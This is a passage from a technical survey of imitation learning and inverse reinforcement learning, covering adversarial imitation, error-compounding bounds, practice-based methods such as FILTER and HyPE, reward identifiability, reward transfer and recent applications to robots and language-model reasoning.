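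Their method relies on the **occupancy measure** $\rho_\pi(s,a)$, which records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action. In a task of $T$ steps, it is the expected number of visits. (Ho and Ermon use endless tasks in which later visits count for less.) The expected cost of a policy depends only on this measure:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a) .$$

The measure also determines the policy, because the probability of an action is its share of the visits to that state:

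$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho_\pi(s,a')} .$$

A learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure therefore matches the expert's action probabilities in every state the expert visits. If the expert passes the obstacle on the left half the time, the learner must too. A learner that always goes left has the wrong measure, and so does one that drives straight ahead.

This result covers policies that depend only on the current state. If an expert repeats its earlier choice at the next obstacle, but the state does not record that choice, the learner can match how often the expert makes each choice at each obstacle without repeating its own earlier choice.

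Ho and Ermon proved that when an unrestricted cost is learned by maximum causal entropy, the best policy for that cost has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. The learned costs are the multipliers that enforce this match, just as the reward weights enforced the match of feature counts. Abbeel and Ng's method is the special case in which only a few features have to match.

Exact matching is a poor goal with limited data, because the learner could never enter a state that is missing from the recordings. Ho and Ermon therefore used a softer comparison, borrowed from generative adversarial networks, which train one network to produce realistic images and another to spot the fakes. Here a classifier $D(s,a)$, called the discriminator, estimates the probability that a pair of state and action came from the learner and not from the expert. The full problem is

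$$\min_\pi\max_D\; \mathbb E_\pi[\ln D(s,a)]+\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\ln(1-D(s,a))]-\lambda H(\pi),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the causal entropy and $\lambda$ sets its importance. Training alternates between two steps: improve the discriminator on runs from both sides, then use reinforcement learning to lower the learner's cost, $\ln D(s,a)$. A blog post, *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, points out that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has a similar structure, since its weights also serve to tell the expert from the learner.

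The best possible discriminator is $D=\rho_\pi/(\rho_\pi+\rho_{\pi^*})$. The table shows the costs it would produce at the obstacle for a learner that goes left too often.

| Route | Expert | Learner | $D$ | Learner's cost, $\ln D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 50% | 80% | 0.62 | −0.49 |
| Right | 50% | 10% | 0.17 | −1.79 |
| Crash | 0% | 10% | 1 | 0 |

The right-hand route now has the highest reward and crashing the lowest, so the next update moves the learner towards that route. Once both safe routes have a probability of one half, $D$ is 0.5 for each, and neither has a higher reward than the other.

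At that point, the discriminator's output also no longer indicates which route is better. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) therefore notes that the method does not fully count as inverse reinforcement learning, because it doesn't recover the reward. The method produces a policy without the compact, transferable description of the task that Ng and Russell had wanted.

Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 steps each from trained experts. It almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the harder tasks. On a simulated humanoid, it equalled the expert with every amount of data tested, while cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Two methods that matched a fixed set of features did worse than random actions on a simulated four-legged robot.

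Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than the adversarial method on one task, in which an arm reaches for a target. Cloning also needs no practice in the environment, whereas the adversarial method needed about as much as it had taken to train the expert from rewards.

The experiments scored the learners on the task's cost, not on how well they copied the expert's randomness, so the claim that adversarial imitation can reproduce a stochastic policy rests on the mathematics. In practice, training can also fall short of the theoretical match. A Stanford HAI article reports that Garg, a researcher there, considers solving for a policy and a reward against each other hard to stabilise and poorly suited to scaling to complex situations. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still uses the formulation as a starting point for studying imitation among several agents.

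## Whether inverse reinforcement learning escapes these limits

Researchers have claimed that inverse reinforcement learning has four advantages over copying actions: it avoids compounding error, needs no repeated corrections from a human, copes with random or imperfect experts, and learns a reward that still applies when the setting changes. Each claim holds under some conditions, but those conditions often have little to do with the reward itself.

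### Compounding error

A clone goes wrong on long tasks because it trains only on the expert's states. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods also run the learner during training. If the learner's van drifts off the road, the run differs from the expert's, and the learned reward can penalise the drift.

Swamy, Choudhury, Bagnell and Wu turned this argument into a bound in 2021, and Swamy (2026), in *Efficient Interactive Learning*, a doctoral thesis, extends the analysis. It starts from a set of candidate cost functions that contains the true one. Suppose that for every function in the set, the learner's average cost per step is within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. The true cost is one of these functions, so

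$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \varepsilon T .$$

This approach is called **moment matching**, where a moment is the average of some function over a policy's runs. Abbeel and Ng's feature counts are an example. The same analysis covers behaviour cloning and DAgger, where $u$ is again recoverability.

| Method | What it compares with the expert | What it needs | Extra cost, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
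| Inverse reinforcement learning with practice | Costs over the learner's own runs | The environment | $\varepsilon T$ |
| Behaviour cloning | Actions in the recorded states | Recordings only | $\varepsilon T^2$ |
| DAgger | Actions in the states the learner reaches | The environment and an expert to query | $u\varepsilon T$ |

The table overstates the advantage of inverse reinforcement learning, because $\varepsilon$ measures something different in each row. In the earlier fork example, the learner takes the wrong road in 10% of runs. Its error rate of 0.001 per step gave a cloning bound of 10. Its cost per step differs from the expert's by 0.1, so the moment-matching bound is $0.1 \times 100$, which is also 10. Swamy acknowledges that when mistakes can't be undone, keeping $\varepsilon$ constant on longer tasks may require the rate of wrong actions to shrink in proportion to $1/T$.

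The main advantage of inverse reinforcement learning is that training counts the full cost of a wrong turn, so the learner can change its behaviour to avoid it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three parallel rows, of which the top two are safe. The expert always stays in the middle row. Suppose the learner slips down one row at its second step in 10% of runs and then goes straight on. A clone copies the expert's first action and stays in the middle row, so it ends up in the bottom row in 10% of runs and has an expected extra cost of 9.9 over 100 steps. A learner that has practised its later steps can move to the top row on its first step, so a slip only takes it back to the middle.

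That detour works only if the candidate costs treat the top and middle rows as equally good. If they include a penalty for leaving the middle row, a learner that has to match the expert under every candidate can't take the detour.

A learner that knows the dynamics can calculate where its actions lead without trying them. For a deterministic expert and a learner with a separate record for each state, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that the expected extra cost then falls from the order of $|\mathcal S|T^2/n$ to at most the order of

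$$\min\left\{\frac{|\mathcal S|\,T^{3/2}}{n},\; T\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|}{n}}\right\}.$$

With 10 states, $T = 100$, 10,000 demonstrations and the constants set to 1, this lowers the bound from 10 to 1. The algorithm, MIMIC-MD, copies the expert exactly in the states the demonstrations cover. In the remaining states, it uses the known dynamics to choose actions that make its overall pattern of behaviour as close as possible to the expert's. The paper proves no such improvement for a random expert.

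In *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) showed that the exponent of 3/2 is the best possible in general. They also found one case where it helps to assume that the expert is optimal for some reward, as early inverse reinforcement learning did. Under this assumption, in tasks with three states and a reward only at the end, a learner that knows the dynamics can achieve an expected reward that falls short of the expert's by an amount on the order of $1/n$, whatever the task's length. The same assumption does not improve the worst case when the dynamics are unknown.

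MIMIC-MD doesn't infer a reward, so its advantage comes entirely from knowing the dynamics. A method that infers a reward from recordings alone has no such advantage, and the exponential lower bound for continuous actions applies to it too. Foster and colleagues proved that cloning with log loss can also avoid the quadratic bound if the policy class contains the expert. Swamy replies that the case for practice depends mainly on policy classes that don't contain the expert.

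### Practice instead of corrections

Once the demonstrations are recorded, inverse reinforcement learning needs no more labels from the expert. Instead, the learner practises, and it must solve a new reinforcement learning problem each time the reward changes.

This can take an extremely large number of interactions. Suppose a task is a tree in which the agent chooses between two branches 50 times, and each candidate reward is nonzero at only one leaf. To find that leaf, the learner may have to try about $2^{50}$ leaves, or a million billion. Swamy and colleagues prove that, in general, the number of interactions can grow as $|\mathcal A|^T$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. The demonstrations already contain a route to a good leaf, but ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't use it.

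Their remedy is to start practice runs from states that the expert visited. One version works backwards:

1. Place the learner in an expert state at the last step and choose a policy for that step.
2. Place it in an expert state one step earlier, try different actions, and let the policy already chosen finish the run.
3. Choose a policy for this step whose results match the expert's under every candidate reward.
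4. Repeat until the first step.

Each round requires at most on the order of

$$\frac{T^3|\mathcal A|^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{|\Pi||\mathcal F|}{\delta}$$

interactions, where $\mathcal F$ is the set of candidate rewards and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. This is polynomial in $T$, so the speed-up is exponential in theory. Neither figure is practical, though. With two actions, $T = 100$, a million policies and a million rewards, guaranteeing an extra cost of at most 1% of $T$ with 99% confidence in each round would take about $10^{18}$ interactions if the constant is 1. The tree would take about $10^{30}$.

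Always starting practice from the expert's states also brings back the $\varepsilon T^2$ bound, because the learner gets too little practice in the states its own early mistakes lead to. Swamy and colleagues therefore suggest FILTER, a compromise that starts some practice runs from expert states and others from the normal starting point.

The researchers tested FILTER on three simulated walking and running robots and on two versions of a large maze that a four-legged robot has to cross. Cloning would have matched the expert on the walking and running tasks with the 25 demonstrations provided, so the researchers made these tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one. Averaged over ten training runs, FILTER found good policies faster than standard inverse reinforcement learning on four of the five tasks, and it also did better than cloning on four. Starting half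 of the learner's attempts from expert states worked best for walking and running. Starting all of them there worked best in the maze, where the main difficulty is finding the goal.

In a later comparison described in Swamy's thesis, however, FILTER scored zero in the maze, as did all the other earlier methods that relied on practice. According to the thesis, the strongest 2023 results came from training that also mixed in the expert's recorded actions, so starting from good states was evidently not enough by itself.

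### Practice without resets

A real humanoid can't be placed halfway through a backflip, as it could be in a simulator, so the thesis describes two later methods that don't require putting the robot in arbitrary states. If the learner does as well as the expert on average over the sequence of candidate rewards, it will also do about as well under the true reward, so it doesn't have to find the best policy for every candidate.

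The simpler method, HyPE, trains on a mixture of the expert's data and the learner's own. The other, HyPER, also learns a model of the environment and starts practice runs from expert states inside that model. On simulated walking and running tasks with 64 demonstrations and random disturbances, the two methods earned the highest rewards, and their advantage was larger on the harder tasks. HyPE used a million steps of practice and HyPER used 150,000. With only five demonstrations, HyPE still did best, but HyPER got worse, probably because it had too little data to learn a good model.

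Cloning was harder to beat in the maze. HyPE did worse than cloning unless it could also be reset to expert states in the real environment. Without such resets, HyPER did slightly better than cloning, and it needed only about a tenth as much practice as HyPE with resets to match cloning.

Inverse reinforcement learning removes the need for expert labels, but training a real robot with it may still require a person. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes almost 28 hours to complete a million steps, and about four hours to complete 150,000. During that time, someone usually has to put objects back between attempts and stop the robot from damaging anything.

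### Experts who act at random or make mistakes

In the maximum entropy model, a choice becomes exponentially less likely the worse it is, as if every mistake were a random slip. The model fits badly if the expert keeps making the same mistake.

Suppose a driver takes the motorway on 90% of trips, although it is five minutes slower than the alternative, and one minute is worth one unit of reward. If the model includes a bonus $b$ for using the motorway, it has to satisfy

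$$b - 5 = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 2.2,$$

so $b \approx 7.2$. The model concludes that the driver likes the motorway enough to give up 7.2 minutes for it. A driver who has no such preference, but wrongly believes that the motorway saves 2.2 minutes, would behave in exactly the same way. Recording more trips only makes the wrong estimate more precise. A navigation system that used this reward in another town would send people on slower routes that they don't want.

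Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that this problem is very general. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, they describe behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. Many combinations of reward and planner explain the same behaviour equally well. The driver could be a rational person who likes motorways, a person with no preferences who follows a fixed habit, or a person who hates motorways and always chooses the option they like least.

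Choosing the simplest explanation won't reliably find the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that absurd pairs like the last two are about as simple as any explanation can be, and probably simpler than the truth, since real human biases are complicated. The learner therefore needs assumptions about people that it can't get from their behaviour alone. These assumptions matter a great deal if the learner has to help the driver or plan somewhere new, but less if it only has to reproduce the driver's habits on the same roads, where every pair predicts the same thing.

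Hidden information creates a similar problem. In the earlier two-door example, a learner with the right reward could work out that it should look through the window first, which a clone never would. But the expert never looked, so the demonstrations don't show how much looking reduces the reward. A learner trained to match how often the expert visits each state would even be penalised for looking.

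Inferring a reward also doesn't remove the basic statistical difficulty of learning from a random expert, because the learner still has to estimate the expert's preferences from a limited number of choices. A compact reward can reduce this difficulty by pooling evidence, as it did for the Pittsburgh taxi drivers, but only if it uses the right features.

The choice of what to match also determines whether averaging is a problem. In a simulated forest in Swamy's thesis, the expert flew a drone around trees on either side. DAgger matched the average action and hit the first tree, even with the expert's corrections. A variant that scored only whether the drone swerved clear, regardless of direction, got through the forest. It still queried the expert, so the improvement came from a better measure of success and not from removing the human. The test used a single forest layout.

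### When a reward transfers

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) suggests that a learned reward may carry over to different robots with similar tasks. Whether it does depends on which of the many rewards that fit the demonstrations the learner has found. The maximum entropy model makes it possible to say how much remains undetermined. Its equations rearrange to

$$r(s,a) = \ln\pi^*(a\mid s) + \tilde V(s) - \mathbb E\big[\tilde V(s')\mid s,a\big].$$

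Even if we knew the dynamics and the expert's exact action probabilities, we could choose any value of $\tilde V$ for each non-final state, and the equation would give a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly. Each choice adds or subtracts reward when the agent enters a state and reverses that change when it leaves, so the changes cancel out over a run.

Bonuses and penalties that cancel out in a learned reward may stop cancelling when the environment changes. For example, a learned reward might give +3 for turning left at a junction, because the road leads to a square, and −3 for leaving the square. If roadworks then turn the left-hand road into a dead end, a robot that turns left still gets the bonus but never incurs the penalty, so a robot that maximises this reward may drive into the dead end.

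One solution is to observe the expert in environments with different dynamics, since a reward that explains the behaviour in one may fail in another. Another is to assume the reward depends only on the state. Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine assumed this in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They proved that their method can recover such a reward up to a constant if each action has a deterministic outcome and the states are suitably connected.

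Their transfer experiment used a simulated four-legged robot that ran forwards. After learning a reward from demonstrations, they shrank and disabled two of its legs, so that the old way of running no longer worked, and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The new policy scored about 130 when the reward depended only on the state, and about −41 when it could also depend on the action. Training on the true reward gave about 315, so even the better learned reward transferred only partly. Even with a transferred reward, the robot still had to learn to move again through practice.

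### Comparisons on robots and language models

*A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest recent robot comparison. Its method, SAILOR, starts with an ordinary diffusion policy trained by cloning. Then, as the robot practises, SAILOR learns a model that predicts the results of the robot's actions and a reward that scores how closely those results resemble the expert's.

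The cloned policy first proposes a plan of eight steps. SAILOR generates many slight variations of this plan, predicts the outcome of each, and carries out the first step of the best one before planning again. It periodically trains the cloned policy on the improved actions, which resembles DAgger with the planner in place of the human.

Jain and colleagues compared SAILOR with diffusion policies on 12 manipulation tasks with camera images, using three amounts of demonstration data. SAILOR consistently did better with the same demonstrations, and it still did better when the diffusion policies had about 5 to 10 times as many. However, SAILOR had practised in the environment and the diffusion policies had not. The result shows that practice can help more than many extra demonstrations, but not how much of the gain came from inferring a reward.

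In language models, the main advantage of inferring a reward may be that a model can learn to reason without examples of reasoning. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained models to reason using only questions and expert answers. Supervised imitation teaches a model to produce the answers, but the data contains no reasoning to copy. Their method, RARO, lets the model write its own reasoning and rewards the model if its final answer passes for the expert's.

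The same model acts as the critic. It compares an expert answer with a generated one and either picks the expert's or marks the two as tied. An earlier version judged one answer at a time, and training became unstable. As the generated answers improved, that critic could only guess, and its rewards became mostly noise.

Cai and colleagues compared RARO with behaviour cloning, which fine-tunes the model on the expert's answers, and with other methods that also had no program to check answers. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to make 24, RARO improved accuracy by 13.7 percentage points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, nearly matching reinforcement learning with an answer checker. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain was 8.2 points on general mathematics problems. In poetry writing, judged by GPT-5, the model's win rate against the expert's poems rose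 by 19.1 points.

Learning a reward first adds no information to the human data, but Swamy argues that it can still help because a reward can be much simpler than the policy it leads to. In a maze, the reward only has to identify the goal, while a policy has to specify the right turn at every junction. The learner can then infer the reward from the data and work out the policy through practice.

The thesis tests this idea on models that write summaries, using preferences between pairs of summaries instead of demonstrations. Learning a reward and then practising worked better than training the policy directly on the same preferences. When the summaries were only two words long, and so hardly more difficult to write than to judge, the advantage shrank to about one percentage point at most. It disappeared when summaries were scored by their overlap with a hidden reference summary, which makes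 judging a summary about as hard as writing it.
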